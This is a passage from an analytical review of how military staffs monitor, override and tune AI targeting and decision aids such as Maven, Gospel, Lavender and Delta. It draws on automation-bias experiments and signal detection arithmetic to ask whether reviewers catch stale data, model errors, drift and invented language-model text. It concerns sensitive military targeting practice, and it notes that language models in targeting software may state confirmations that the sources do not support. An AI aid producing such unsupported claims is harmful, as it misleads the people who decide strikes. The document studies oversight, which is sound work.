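# Adjusting and overriding military AI decision aids, and whether staffs notice when the algorithm goes wrong

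## AI decision aids, the staffs who use them, and what counts as deviation

An AI decision aid, which many writers call a decision-support system, is software that recommends, ranks or summarises for a person who formally decides. Armed forces use these aids to find and rank targets, merge reports from many sensors into one picture, plan resupply and propose courses of action. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) describes them as computerised tools whose analyses, recommendations and predictions inform human decisions, a description that also covers much routine software. Their use on a large scale is newer. Maven Smart System, the main American aid, began as an experiment by one US Army corps in August 2020, and in September 2026 a Pentagon official said it had more than 100,000 users, according to *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026).

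Most people who work with an aid are on a commander's staff, the officers and enlisted specialists who gather information, check it and prepare decisions. The headquarters that writes the plan often also chooses the aid's settings, and its subordinate commanders have smaller staffs of their own. When the aid goes wrong, its users can override it, which means rejecting or replacing a single output, or tune it, which means changing a threshold, constraint, weight or mode that affects all later outputs. They can do either only if someone notices the problem. How reliably staffs notice, especially when short of time, is a harder question, and evidence can help answer it only once it is clear what they should be noticing.

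### From sensor to commander

Suppose a drone films a tree line, and a vision model marks a shape in the footage as a rocket launcher. In Maven, the user sees a yellow box around a possible target and blue outlines around friendly forces and no-strike zones, according to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system* (2026). The aid links the detection to any records it has of the place, such as earlier sightings or intercepted signals. An analyst checks the box against the footage and decides whether to believe it. A staff officer in the targeting cell considers whether the launcher matters enough to strike today, chooses a weapon, which Maven can also recommend, and nominates the target. A military lawyer considers whether the launcher is a lawful objective, whether the expected civilian harm would be excessive and which precautions are feasible. The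 commander approves or refuses the strike. After approval, Maven sends the target data and the fire order to an artillery unit, according to Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco's *Beyond Targeting* (2026), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET).

Four people have now handled the recommendation, but together they may provide closer to one check than four. The analyst has the footage, but the lawyer may have only a target folder and the commander only a summary of it. If the folder is wrong about what stands at those coordinates, a careful legal opinion will be wrong too. Captain Timothy Hawkins, a spokesman for US Central Command, told Manson (2026), in *US military relying on AI as tool to speed Iran operations*, that AI does the initial screening of incoming data so that human analysts can focus on higher-level analysis and verification. The quality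 of that verification then depends heavily on what the analysts can see and for how long.

Four systems dominate public discussion in 2026. Palantir's Maven draws on more than 150 data sources and proposes targets and weapons. Palantir says the software makes no lethal decisions and that humans select and approve the targets, according to a Reuters story reprinted in Newsmax's *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026). Israel's Gospel proposes buildings and other structures as targets. Lavender, also Israeli, rates individuals for suspected membership of armed groups, according to press accounts that the Israeli army disputes. Ukraine's Delta puts drone video, radio intercepts and satellite images on one shared map. When an officer enters a soldier's coordinates, a marker appears for every nearby unit and attack drones can launch within minutes, according to New York Times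 reporting recounted in Digi24's *Delta, cea mai puternică armă a Ucrainei*. Asharq Al-Awsat's *«دلتا»... «العين الرقمية» لأوكرانيا في حربها التكنولوجية مع روسيا* puts the number of Delta users at about 250,000, and Mukhina's *Germany set to be first NATO country to use DELTA* (2026) reports that Germany is likely to become the first NATO country to adopt it.

The armed forces that own these aids generally describe the human role as "in the loop", meaning that nothing happens until a person approves. A person "on the loop" supervises a system that acts by itself unless that person stops it, as with the Patriot and Aegis air defence systems once their operators have switched on automatic engagement. The difference matters for rules such as DoD Directive 3000.09, the US policy on autonomy in weapon systems. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*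 (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) compares the two classes of system at length. In practice the difference can be small, because someone who approves each item within seconds, with no means of checking it, is formally in the loop but contributes about as much as a supervisor who never intervenes.

Many Western armies also profess mission command, under which the higher commander states what to achieve and why, and leaves subordinates to work out how. The purpose and desired end state make up the commander's intent, which subordinates are to serve when their orders no longer fit events. Decision aids complicate this because somebody has to translate the intent into priorities, thresholds and exclusion lists before the software can use it, and the software keeps applying them after the situation changes. A captain who realises that his own side now needs a bridge can question the order to destroy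 it, but an aid that gives bridges a high score will keep that bridge near the top of its ranking until a person changes the score.

### Four kinds of deviation

Deviation is output that departs from the facts, from the aid's tested performance or from the commander's intent. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, describes monitoring as a search for cues, whose success depends on whether the cues are accessible, observable and timely for the person overseeing the system. It is therefore useful for a staff to sort deviations by which of four places the cue appears in.

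Stale or wrong input data is the most ordinary case. The model may work perfectly but draw on a record of a building that was a barracks when an analyst entered it in the database and is now something else. To see this, a reviewer needs the date and origin of the record, plus a recent look at the place from a source that does not feed the same database. Delta provides some of this information. According to Digi24, selecting a marker opens a window with the time of first detection and the history of attacks. Staffs produced stale data long before they had AI. In the American air tasking cycle, the target list closes 36 hours before the strikes, and planners have kept much of it in spreadsheets and slides whose versions diverge between commands. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco note that Army supply reports have a reputation for being incomplete and inaccurate. A bad report looks as reliable on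 an aid's display as a good one. Missing data can also mislead. In one of their examples, a scheduling aid finds two suitable aircraft and two available pilots for a mission but cannot check whether the pilots are qualified on the missile, because that information exists only at the squadron.

Model error is a misreading of good data. To catch a single misreading, a reviewer needs the raw image and the skill and time to interpret it. The aid's confidence score is a weak substitute, since classifiers can report a wrong answer with high confidence. Drift, a change in the world or in the input data that makes a model less accurate than when it was tested, is harder to catch because no single output reveals it. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that finds flooded buildings in overhead images. If trained on Houston, it would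 not necessarily work on Russia or Germany, where the landscape looks different. Operators can sometimes see such a decline easily, according to the paper, but not always. Showing it would take a tally of outputs over days or weeks, scored against ground truth (what was in fact the case), or failing that, a statistical test on the incoming data. A watch officer has neither unless somebody else keeps them, and there may be no such person. When the US Government Accountability Office, the congressional watchdog, surveyed officials from ten Pentagon AI projects, three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The sample was small, at ten of more than 300 projects, and some of the ten were at an early stage.

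Large language models, which characteristically make things up, are now part of targeting software. People familiar with the Iran operations told Manson that Maven was running Anthropic's Claude among other such models. A language model can write that two sources confirm a launcher when only one does, or none, and the text reads equally well in each case. A reviewer therefore needs a link from each claim to the underlying report, and has to open it. Checking one claim is easy, because the report either supports it or doesn't, but checking several hundred in a few hours is much harder. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco would limit language models to narrow jobs, such as preparing sanitised versions of documents for partner nations. Probasco and colleagues worry about the all-purpose "battle buddy", because its conversational interface encourages operators to use it for tasks that nobody has tested.

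The last kind of deviation is output that follows its settings faithfully but no longer serves the commander's intent, even though the data and the model are both right. A reviewer can see the problem only by knowing the commander's current intent and which settings produced the ranking. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, before the current aids existed, General Tommy Franks repeatedly wanted existing targets that had risen in priority struck within a day or two, but the air planning cycle had a 72-hour lead and could not swap in dozens of them at such short notice. *Beyond Targeting* describes his frustration from first-hand observation. Every entry in the existing schedule could have been accurate even though the schedule no longer matched his priorities. Franks noticed at once because the priorities were his own, but a battalion staff several levels down, working from an aid's ranked list,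 might not have heard that they had changed. This kind of deviation is also the hardest to score, because two competent officers can disagree about whether an output serves the intent.

### Trusting too much and trusting too little

Automation bias means relying on an automated aid more than its accuracy warrants. It produces commission errors, in which a person acts on the aid's wrong advice, and omission errors, in which a person misses a problem because the aid did not flag it. An analyst makes a commission error by approving a "launcher" that is really a grain truck, and an omission error by not looking for an ambulance beside a real launcher because the aid did not mark one. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe a variant in which officers trained to double-check everything may stop because they assume the aid has already done the cross-checking.

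Algorithm aversion is the rejection of an aid's advice even though it is correct, or more accurate than one's own judgment. Aversion and automation bias are both failures to trust the aid the right amount, but a cure for automation bias does not necessarily cure aversion. A stern lecture on the aid's failures will probably make a staff reject more of its output, right or wrong, so commission errors fall and wrongful rejections rise. Praise for the aid would do the reverse. To reduce both errors, a staff needs to be better able to tell wrong output from right, through better evidence on the screen, more time or more skill. The same staff can also have both faults at once, by approving targets from a familiar model without scrutiny while ignoring correct warnings from a new one.

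The right amount of trust also depends on who is better at the task. In the model of advice-taking in *Beyond AI advice* (2026), a neutral attitude to the advice works best when the person and the AI are about equally accurate. A general inclination to accept advice improves results when the AI is more accurate, but can hurt them when the person is. A high acceptance rate alone therefore doesn't show whether a staff trusts its aid too much, since a staff that accepts 97% of an excellent aid's output may be doing its job properly.

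### A thousand recommendations

Signal detection theory can separate the two faults. It treats a wrong recommendation as the signal that a reviewer tries to detect. The hit rate is the share of wrong recommendations that the reviewer catches, and the false-alarm rate is the share of right ones that the reviewer rejects. These rates are used to calculate sensitivity and the criterion. Sensitivity, written d′, measures how well the reviewer can tell wrong recommendations from right ones. The criterion measures how much evidence of a problem the reviewer requires before rejecting a recommendation. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), whose overseers are language models rather than people, describes sensitivity as "how far apart flawed and sound work look to the overseer".

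The simplest version of the theory assumes that the impression of trouble varies from item to item along two bell curves of equal width, one for sound outputs and one for wrong ones. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) defines d′ as the distance between the centres of the curves, in standard deviations. To calculate it, convert each rate into its position on a standard normal curve, z, and subtract:

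d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Suppose a hypothetical aid issues 1,000 recommendations, of which 50 are wrong. A reviewer with a 70% hit rate and a 10% false-alarm rate flags 35 of the 50 wrong recommendations and 95 of the 950 sound ones. Roughly one in four of those 130 flags is correct, and 15 errors go through. The table compares this reviewer with four others.

| Reviewer (hypothetical) | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Errors let through | Sound outputs rejected | d′ |
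|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unhurried | 70% | 10% | 15 | 95 | 1.8 |
| Hurried, and sees less | 40% | 10% | 30 | 95 | 1.0 |
| Sees as well, but trusts more | 40% | 2% | 30 | 19 | 1.8 |
| Sees as well, but suspects more | 90% | 30% | 5 | 285 | 1.8 |
| Approves everything | 0% | 0% | 50 | 0 | undefined |

If haste cuts the hit rate to 40%, twice as many errors get through. But two reviewers in the table have a 40% hit rate, and they need different remedies. The hurried reviewer can no longer tell good advice from bad and needs time or better evidence. The trusting reviewer still can but has stopped acting on the difference, so a warning might help. Readers cannot tell the two apart if a report gives only the number of missed errors. The suspicious reviewer, who illustrates the effect of the lecture described in the previous section, catches ten more errors than the unhurried one but also rejects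 sound advice 190 more times.

Overall accuracy is a poor guide here, because the reviewer who approves everything handles 950 of the 1,000 items correctly, while the unhurried reviewer handles 890. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) makes a related criticism of much research on human-AI teams. It argues that two designs can produce the same accuracy even when one of them changes how much evidence people want before they decide, and that the usual measures of performance and reliance don't detect this change.

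How suspicious should a reviewer be? The answer depends on how rare errors are and what each mistake costs. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) derives the best criterion from the probability of a signal and the ratio of costs to benefits. Counting only the costs of mistakes, the rule is to reject an output when the evidence is at least β times as likely to come from a wrong output as from a sound one, where

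β = (share of sound outputs ÷ share of wrong outputs) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss)

With 950 sound and 50 wrong, the first factor is 19. If both mistakes are equally bad, a reviewer with a d′ of 1.8 should reject so rarely that they catch only about 12 of the 50 errors. The unhurried reviewer in the table behaves as though a missed error were about ten times as bad as a wrongful rejection, and the suspicious one as though it were nearly forty times as bad. Ten looks far too low if the missed error is a strike on a school, but less obviously so if the wrongful rejection leaves a launcher free to fire on friendly troops. How to weigh the two mistakes is a command judgment, and a headquarters that doesn't make it leaves each reviewer to make it privately.

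These calculations leave out omission errors. The 1,000 items include only what the aid put forward, not what it failed to put forward, such as the unmarked ambulance. A staff could therefore score well on every row of the table and still make omission errors repeatedly.

### Under ninety seconds each

One reviewer working 24 hours without a break would have about 86 seconds for each of the 1,000 recommendations, or about 43 seconds if they worked only a twelve-hour shift. Ten reviewers, with five on duty at any time, would have about seven minutes for each.

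Eighty-six seconds is probably enough to look at an image and decide whether the box surrounds a launcher, but it is not enough to request a new drone pass, call the squadron or read the three intelligence reports behind a summary. Haste is therefore likely to hurt the detection of some errors more than others. Hurried reviewers may still catch a vision model's gross misreadings. Stale records, invented text and outdated priorities are harder to catch because reviewers must look for evidence beyond the screen, and they will drop those searches first when short of time.

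Strike counts from the 2026 campaign against Iran don't show how long anyone spent checking each target, because staffs develop many targets long before a war starts. American forces hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, by Manson's account, and Harper reports that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, credited Maven with helping to strike 13,000 in 38 days, or about 340 a day. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then director of the agency that ran Maven, has said that the system can generate 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour, according to a third-hand report in Tom's Hardware. If a cell of 20 people split the review of output at that rate, each person would have 72 seconds per item.

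Using Maven, a team of 20 in the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps did targeting work that had taken 2,000 people in 2003, according to Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco. The comparison measures labour and gives no hit rate for either team. Some of the other 1,980 people presumably caught mistakes, if only by entering the same coordinates a second time. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco also warn that a capable aid may lead commanders to underestimate how many people and how much time the remaining judgment calls require. Critics told a hearing in Washington in September 2026 that AI targeting may already move faster than humans can authenticate it (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

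### Why a second reviewer may add little

The natural remedy is to add a second reviewer, which could bring a large gain for one extra salary. If he also catches 70% of errors, and his misses are independent of the first reviewer's, he should catch 70% of the 15 errors the first reviewer missed, leaving four or five.

The condition about the misses may not hold. Suppose the 15 errors were missed because the screen looked exactly as it would for a sound recommendation, for example because the record was old and the display didn't give its age. A second reviewer at the same screen cannot tell these 15 from sound outputs, so he rejects 10% of them, the same share as for sound ones. He catches one or two by chance and also rejects about 86 more sound recommendations. A third and a fourth reviewer would do no better. Real errors will lie somewhere between the two extremes, since a new reviewer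 does catch simple lapses of attention. But where the fault is in the shared data, it is better to add someone with another source, such as a recent image, a liaison officer who knows the street, or the original report instead of the summary.

The order in which people see things matters as well. *Beyond AI advice* compares the usual arrangement, in which a person sees the AI's advice and then decides, with one in which a person and the AI judge separately and a second person decides only if they disagree. Write p for the probability that a person is right and q for the AI. The separate arrangement is then right with probability

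pq + p(1 − q)p + (1 − p)qp

If both are right 80% of the time, the formula gives just under 90%. The first term covers the cases in which the person and the AI agree on the correct answer, and the other two cover those in which they disagree and the tie-breaker chooses correctly. But the formula multiplies probabilities, so it holds only if the judgments fail independently. When the person and the AI both rely on the same outdated record, they agree on the wrong answer and nobody consults the tie-breaker.

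### What "reliably detect" would have to mean

The claim that staffs reliably detect bad output is too vague to test. A testable version would specify the kind of deviation, the people, the information they have, the time per item and the share of outputs that are wrong, and would give both a hit rate and a false-alarm rate. One such claim would be that trained targeting analysts with 90 seconds per item and access to recent imagery catch at least 90% of stale-data errors, and reject no more than 5% of sound recommendations, when 5% of items are wrong. That is a demanding standard, corresponding to a d′ of about 2.9, but it would still let through up to 5 of the 50 errors in 1,000 items, and whether that is acceptable depends on what those errors are.

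Measuring how reliably a staff catches errors would also take a lot of testing. A staff that caught 45 of 50 errors would have an observed hit rate of 90%, but with a sample that small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 78% to 97%. To show with 95% confidence that its rate exceeds 90%, a staff would need to catch 29 errors out of 29. If one recommendation in twenty were wrong, it would have to review nearly 600 recommendations to encounter that many errors. The test would then have to be repeated for invented text, and again at night.

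Somebody must also know, from a source other than the aid, which outputs were wrong. CSET's *AI for Military Decision Making* recommends that units document both system flaws and user mistakes, much as the services already report mishaps. Such records would help, but they would miss undiscovered errors, which would be counted as successes. Exercises with planted errors avoid this problem because the organisers know in advance which outputs are wrong. In war, journalists or an inquiry sometimes establish weeks later whether an output was wrong, but often nobody finds out.

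## Laboratory experiments on how people monitor automation

In a laboratory, the experimenter decides when the aid will be wrong, so researchers can count how many errors people catch. The classic experiments simulate a cockpit, because aviation researchers were already worried about "complacent" pilots, and newer ones use chatbots. The tasks are very different from military targeting.

### Four gauges, a joystick and some fuel pumps

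Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, gave 24 adults three tasks on one screen. They used a joystick to keep a target centred and switched pumps on and off to keep two fuel tanks at the right level. They also had to watch four gauges for faults, but a computer did most of this work. Each ten-minute block contained 16 faults. When the computer detected one, a red light came on and the computer fixed the fault within four seconds. When it missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on and the participant had ten seconds to notice and press the right key. Participants knew that the automation was not completely reliable and that they had to catch the faults it missed.

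The experimenters varied the pattern of the computer's misses. For some participants the computer was steady, catching the same number of the 16 faults in every block, either 14 or 9. For others it alternated between 14 and 9. From the second block onwards, people with the alternating computer caught significantly more of its misses. Their detection rate passed 80% after the fourth block, while the rate for people with a steady computer stayed low. The people with the alternating computer were no slower to respond, and both groups had been good at spotting faults when they did the job by hand.

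In the journal article that followed in 1993, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh reported that the gap became substantial after about 20 minutes. They also found that people who only had to watch the gauges caught the computer's misses very efficiently, whether or not its reliability varied. So the faults were not hard to see, but people missed them when the joystick and the pumps also needed their attention. An officer who reviews an aid's output while answering a radio and preparing the next briefing has the same problem.

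To explain why people did worse with a steady computer, Parasuraman and colleagues borrowed the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea that people form an attitude to a device when they first encounter it and harden that attitude each time it behaves the same way. On this account, people using the alternating computer never settled into a fixed attitude. In the last 20 minutes the experimenters switched the automatic monitoring off. People who had worked with a steady computer improved, but they still did not reach the level of those who had worked with the alternating one.

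### Following the aid when the gauges disagree

People miss things without automation too, so an experiment needs a group with no aid to show that an aid caused the misses. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) included one. Its 80 students flew eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes each, according to *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA. The flights contained 100 events that required a button press, such as a gauge entering its red zone. Half the students had an aid that announced events and told them what to press. It failed to announce six events and gave a wrong instruction at six others. The experimenters warned these students that the aid could fail and told them that the gauges and the map were always right.

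Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it failed to flag, or about 41%, while students without the aid missed an average of 0.18 of the same six. (The report's discussion implies 35%, which does not match its average of 2.44.) Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions, or about 65%, although a correct gauge or map on the same screen contradicted each one. Almost a quarter followed all six.

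Yet the students with the aid did better overall, responding correctly to 88.7 of the 100 events, against 83.7 for those without it. The article's abstract says that unaided participants outperformed aided ones, which fits the planted failures but not the total. On average, aided students gave about 11 more correct responses over the 88 events the aid handled properly, and about 6 fewer over the 12 it got wrong. The aid was a net benefit if all mistakes are equally bad, but a net harm if a mistake on an event it got wrong is more than about 1.8 times as bad as a mistake on any other event. If the students had behaved the same way with a worse aid, the gain would have vanished once the aid got about one event in five wrong.

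A targeting cell might do better or worse than these students. The students were working for course credit after ten minutes of full practice, and trained analysts who know that lives are at stake may well check more. But the students could check with one glance at a gauge that was never wrong. An analyst who doubts an old record of a barracks has to find a recent image, which may not settle the question.

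### Not looking

People who follow an aid's wrong instruction when the right answer is on the screen may have failed to look at it, or may have looked and believed the aid anyway. Skitka tried to distinguish these explanations with written scenarios. Seventy students imagined flying a twin-engined aircraft when they heard a bang and smelled smoke. The computer indicated that engine 1 was on fire, while the gauges showed that engine 2 was failing. Each student decided 18 times which engine to shut down, with different reliability figures for the computer and the gauges each time.

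On average they showed no preference for the computer and mostly went with whichever source was more reliable. A second group of 69 students, deciding whether to stop an overheating car, showed no overall preference either. Some individuals did consistently favour the computer or the gauges. Skitka concluded that commission errors come mainly from a failure to check, since people who have both pieces of evidence in front of them weigh them sensibly. The inference is plausible but indirect, because students answering a questionnaire have no joystick to operate and no time limit, and they are given the evidence instead of having to look for it.

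People can also fail to check an aid without overrating it. The aid in the 80-student experiment announced 94% of events, and its users still let it do their checking even though they guessed on average that it announced only about 81%. Users who thought it gave wrong instructions more often tended to make fewer errors, while those who felt that it had taken over responsibility for the task, or that it made them more accurate, tended to make more (the correlations ranged from 0.44 to 0.66). Alberdi et al. (2009) argue that the term "over-reliance" can misdescribe the causes of such errors, and so encourage remedies, such as training, that address only some of them.

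These results fit a rough sequence. Once an aid is monitoring the situation, people move their attention to the jobs it doesn't do. When they do check the aid, they usually find that it was right, so they check less. After a while they know less about the situation than they would have known by hand, so a wrong output is less likely to contradict something they know. They may not realise how little they know. Mosier, Skitka and Heers put airline pilots used to computerised cockpits through simulated flights with planted automation failures. When the pilots explained their decisions afterwards, they were likely to "remember" expected cues that had not been there. An after-action interview can therefore make the checking sound better than it was.

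Skills probably fade more slowly than attention. In another of the 1992 experiments, Parasuraman and colleagues had 24 young adults alternate between ten minutes of manual control and ten minutes with one task automated, and found no lasting drop in performance when people took the task back. Longer use may weaken skills. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) cites a 2025 study of endoscopy as evidence that doctors who repeatedly defer to AI can become worse at diagnosis without it.

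### Why a better aid may get fewer checks

Suppose a check takes 90 seconds and always exposes any error. If the aid is wrong 5% of the time, a reviewer finds one error for every half hour of checking. If the error rate falls to 1%, finding one error takes two and a half hours. A reviewer with other work to do will reasonably check less often, so each remaining error becomes more likely to get through, an effect known as the reliability paradox.

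With a more accurate aid, fewer errors can get through even if the reviewer catches a smaller share of them. In the previous section's example, the aid made 50 errors in a thousand recommendations, and the reviewer caught 70% of them and let 15 through. If the aid improves to 10 errors and the hit rate falls to 30%, only 7 get through. Even a reviewer who had stopped checking would let through no more than 10. A small improvement may not make up for the lower hit rate. If the errors fall from 50 to 40 and the hit rate from 70% to 60%, 16 get through, one more than before.

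The worst case comes later, when the aid deteriorates. Suppose the enemy changes his camouflage and the aid goes back to making 50 errors, but the reviewer doesn't notice and still catches 30% of them. Then 35 errors get through, more than twice as many as with the original aid. The last 20 minutes of the gauge experiment roughly reproduced this situation, and people adapted only partly. A staff would have a harder task than they did, because it is much easier to notice that automation has stopped working entirely than that it has become somewhat worse.

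The gauge experiment doesn't show that higher reliability itself reduces detection. People whose steady computer caught 14 of the 16 faults did about as well as those whose computer caught 9, so it was the constant reliability that reduced detection, not how high it was. But each of these subgroups probably had about six people, too few to rule out a moderate difference, and even the better computer missed two faults every ten minutes. Parasuraman and colleagues suspected that complacency would still limit performance at 99% reliability or more. Testing that in the same way would be slow, because a participant in their experiment met 192 faults in two hours, and a computer that caught 99% of them would have missed about two. Two misses are too few to estimate a participant's detection rate, which is one reason experimenters use aids that fail much more often than any commander would accept.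 A reviewer who has seen no error for a month may behave differently from anyone in these studies.

### Two people at the same screen

Skitka's second experiment tested whether a colleague helps catch the automation's mistakes. It compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs on a similar simulation, again with six silent failures and six wrong instructions. In each pair, one student flew and pressed all the buttons. The other had to help watch the gauges and map, and also had to solve 75 multiplication problems, which stood in for a co-pilot's other duties.

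The pairs did not do detectably better than students working alone. Averaged over both crew sizes, crews missed 1.85 of six silent failures and followed 3.25 of six wrong instructions. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick also report, in the version published in 2000, that teams and individuals were equally likely to make both kinds of error. A student working alone missed about two events in six, so a pair whose members missed events independently would have missed fewer than one. With 48 crews of each size, the experiment should have detected a gap that large, though it could have missed a small benefit.

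The gauges and the map were always right and both students could see them, so bad shared data cannot explain the result. The students didn't look often enough, or they looked at the same times. The multiplication problems must have taken some of the co-pilot's attention. People may also try less hard when somebody else is responsible for the same task, which psychologists call social loafing. Skitka cites an earlier experiment in which people in groups of three made more than twice as many errors spotting brief flashes on a screen as they did alone.

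Automation bias also persisted among professional crews in a parallel NASA simulation with pairs of pilots, according to Skitka, but that study had no solo pilots for comparison and so cannot show whether the second pilot reduced it. For a military staff, the student result is a warning about using a second reviewer who has the same display, a full workload and no separate duty to find errors. It does not show how a second reviewer would do if her only job was to look for reasons to reject the recommendation.

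### A 30-second limit

The cockpit experiments show that people neglect checks when they are busy, but being busy is different from having little time for each decision. In *There is no battlefield exception to human-centered AI*, an opinion piece in Stanford's student newspaper, Gupta (2026) writes that a 30-second limit "roughly tripled the odds" that people would surrender to a faulty AI rather than override it. The figure comes from a preprint by Shaw and Nave, of the Wharton School, who use "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. The result means less than it seems to.

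Shaw and Nave gave people seven puzzles that tempt most people into a quick wrong answer. Participants could consult or ignore a ChatGPT assistant shown next to each puzzle. Hidden instructions made it give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, at random, each with a short rationale. In the first study, with 359 participants and no time limit, people without the assistant got 45.8% of the puzzles right. People with it got 71.0% right when it was set to be correct and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. Those who consulted it and received a wrong answer followed that answer about 80% of the time. Access to the assistant also raised average confidence by about 12 points, although roughly half its answers were wrong.

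The second study had 485 participants, 228 of whom were limited to 30 seconds per puzzle. The time limit hurt performance in general, and accuracy on a puzzle without the assistant fell from 46.9% to 32.6%. People under the limit consulted the assistant slightly less often than those without one. They also followed its advice less, both when it was wrong (72.3% against 74.6%) and when it was right (67.4% against 80.3%).

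Shaw and Nave pooled their three studies and looked at the occasions on which someone had consulted the assistant and it was wrong. People either followed it, rejected it and solved the puzzle, or rejected it and still got the puzzle wrong. The time limit cut successful rejections by about 12 percentage points, to 6.2%, and raised failed ones by about 8 points, to 13.8%. By subtraction, the share of occasions on which people followed the wrong answer rose only from about 76% to 80%. The reported tripling is an odds ratio of 3.19 that compares following with successful rejection alone, and it is large mainly because successful rejection became rare. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 1.03 to 9.88, so the data are compatible with anything from almost no effect to a very large one.

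Haste seems to have reduced people's ability to work out a better answer much more than it increased their willingness to accept a bad one. This matters for a staff because a targeting reviewer, unlike someone solving a puzzle, doesn't have to supply the right answer. He can hold a nomination because something looks wrong and let someone else find out what. Whether he does presumably depends on how much trouble he gets into for delay, which the experiment did not examine.

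Among people who used the assistant at least twice, those with unlimited time still got only 20.4% of the puzzles right when the assistant was wrong, compared with 12.1% for those with a time limit.

### What twenty cents and an answer key did

In the third study, 450 people worked without a time limit. About half received 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned after every puzzle whether they had been right. For all three studies, the table shows how often people who consulted the assistant rejected its advice. The d′ values in the last column are calculated from these group averages, so they are only a rough guide to what any individual could do.

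| Condition in Shaw and Nave's studies | Wrong advice rejected | Right advice rejected | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1, no time limit | 20.2% | 7.3% | 0.6 |
| Study 2, no time limit | 25.4% | 19.7% | 0.2 |
| Study 2, 30 seconds | 27.7% | 32.6% | −0.1 |
| Study 3, no payment or feedback | 20.0% | 12.4% | 0.3 |
| Study 3, payment and feedback | 42.3% | 7.8% | 1.2 |

Without payment and feedback, people could barely tell the assistant's wrong answers from its right ones, with or without a time limit. Under the time limit they rejected right answers slightly more often than wrong ones, but this may be chance, and some of the apparent rejections may have come from people running out of time. Payment and feedback made people reject wrong answers more than twice as often and accept right ones more readily, so they had become better at telling the two apart rather than more suspicious of all advice.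 Even with payment and feedback, they followed more than half of the wrong answers.

The study combined payment with feedback, so it cannot show which of them produced the effect. If it was the feedback, the result would be hard to apply in armed forces, because outside exercises a targeting staff rarely learns whether a recommendation was right, let alone within seconds. The assistant was also wrong half the time, far more often than anyone would tolerate in a fielded aid, and participants would have learned this from the feedback within a few puzzles. With an aid that errs once in a hundred outputs, people would mostly learn from the same feedback that they had been right to agree.

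### Warnings, reminders and accountability

Telling people to check takes much less effort than giving them feedback. Skitka's experiment with pairs also compared three sets of instructions for the students. Some were told that they could verify the aid's instructions against the gauges and map, and others were told that they must. A third group also received an explanation of omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. Students who were told they could verify followed an average of 3.84 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.31 for those told they must and 2.59 for those who received the explanation. Only the explanation made a statistically reliable difference. Half of the crews also saw the word "Verify" beside every instruction from the aid, which had no detectable effect.

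Nothing reduced omission errors. This makes some sense, because a wrong instruction gives a person something to check, while a silent aid doesn't. The student has to look at the gauges regularly without a prompt, while doing other things, and an explanation of omission errors doesn't free any time for that. A targeting staff that has had a good lecture on automation bias might therefore question more of the targets on its list but be no more likely to find an ambulance that the aid left unmarked.

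Skitka does not report how often the students rejected correct instructions under each type of training, so commission errors may have fallen partly because the students became more suspicious of all instructions.

Accountability is a natural remedy for armed forces to try, since a named officer already answers for each decision. Mosier and colleagues tested it by making some of their airline pilots more accountable for their performance, which had no significant effect. But pilots who said they felt accountable for how they worked with the automation were more likely to double-check it and less likely to make errors, regardless of what the experimenters had told them. The link might not be causal, because a careful pilot may both check more and say she feels accountable. Even if it is, requiring officers to sign a target folder would do little for those who don't already feel accountable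 for the aid's mistakes.

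## Experiments with cadets, officers and soldiers

Psychology students and airline pilots are only stand-ins for a targeting staff, but several research groups have now tested military personnel. Two of these groups conclude that military users are more inclined to distrust an aid than to follow it blindly. The evidence for this is weaker than the headline figures make it look, partly because of how the researchers counted.

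### Friend or enemy in ten seconds

*What is Human in Judgment?*, a preprint by Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), reports a May 2025 experiment with 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. Each cadet had to judge whether aircraft were friendly or hostile from their wing taper, wing-tip shape and tail shape. The cadets did five untimed practice rounds with feedback, then ten rounds with a limit of 10 or 7 seconds. The last five rounds were harder, and some of them completely hid one of the three features.

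After answering, the cadet received a message with the verdict of an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst" and could keep or change the first answer. The message also described the adviser as either extensively tested and trained for these conditions or still in testing. The advice was right or wrong at random, regardless of the description. In about one round in nine, the cadet received no advice.

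Kahn and her co-authors compared the cadets with 702 members of the public who had done the same task in 2022, as part of a survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries. To match the cadets, they chose only people aged 25 or under who had been to university.

Kahn and colleagues then looked at the easier rounds in which the advice came from the AI. Cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% of these trials and the public in 9.0%. The paper calls rejecting correct advice algorithm aversion, and cadets did this in 44.4% of trials and the public in 45.1%. They conclude that cadets are less prone to automation bias than the public but just as averse to algorithms, and that both groups reject good advice far more often than they accept bad advice.

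### What the percentages count

Both sets of percentages use every easy trial with AI advice as the denominator, whether the advice was right or wrong. The paper reports 516 such trials, close to the roughly 524 expected from 236 cadets with five easy rounds each and AI advice in four of the nine conditions. This denominator includes trials where the advice was right, in which cadets could not have followed wrong advice. The table gives recalculated percentages, assuming that half the advice was wrong, as the design implies.

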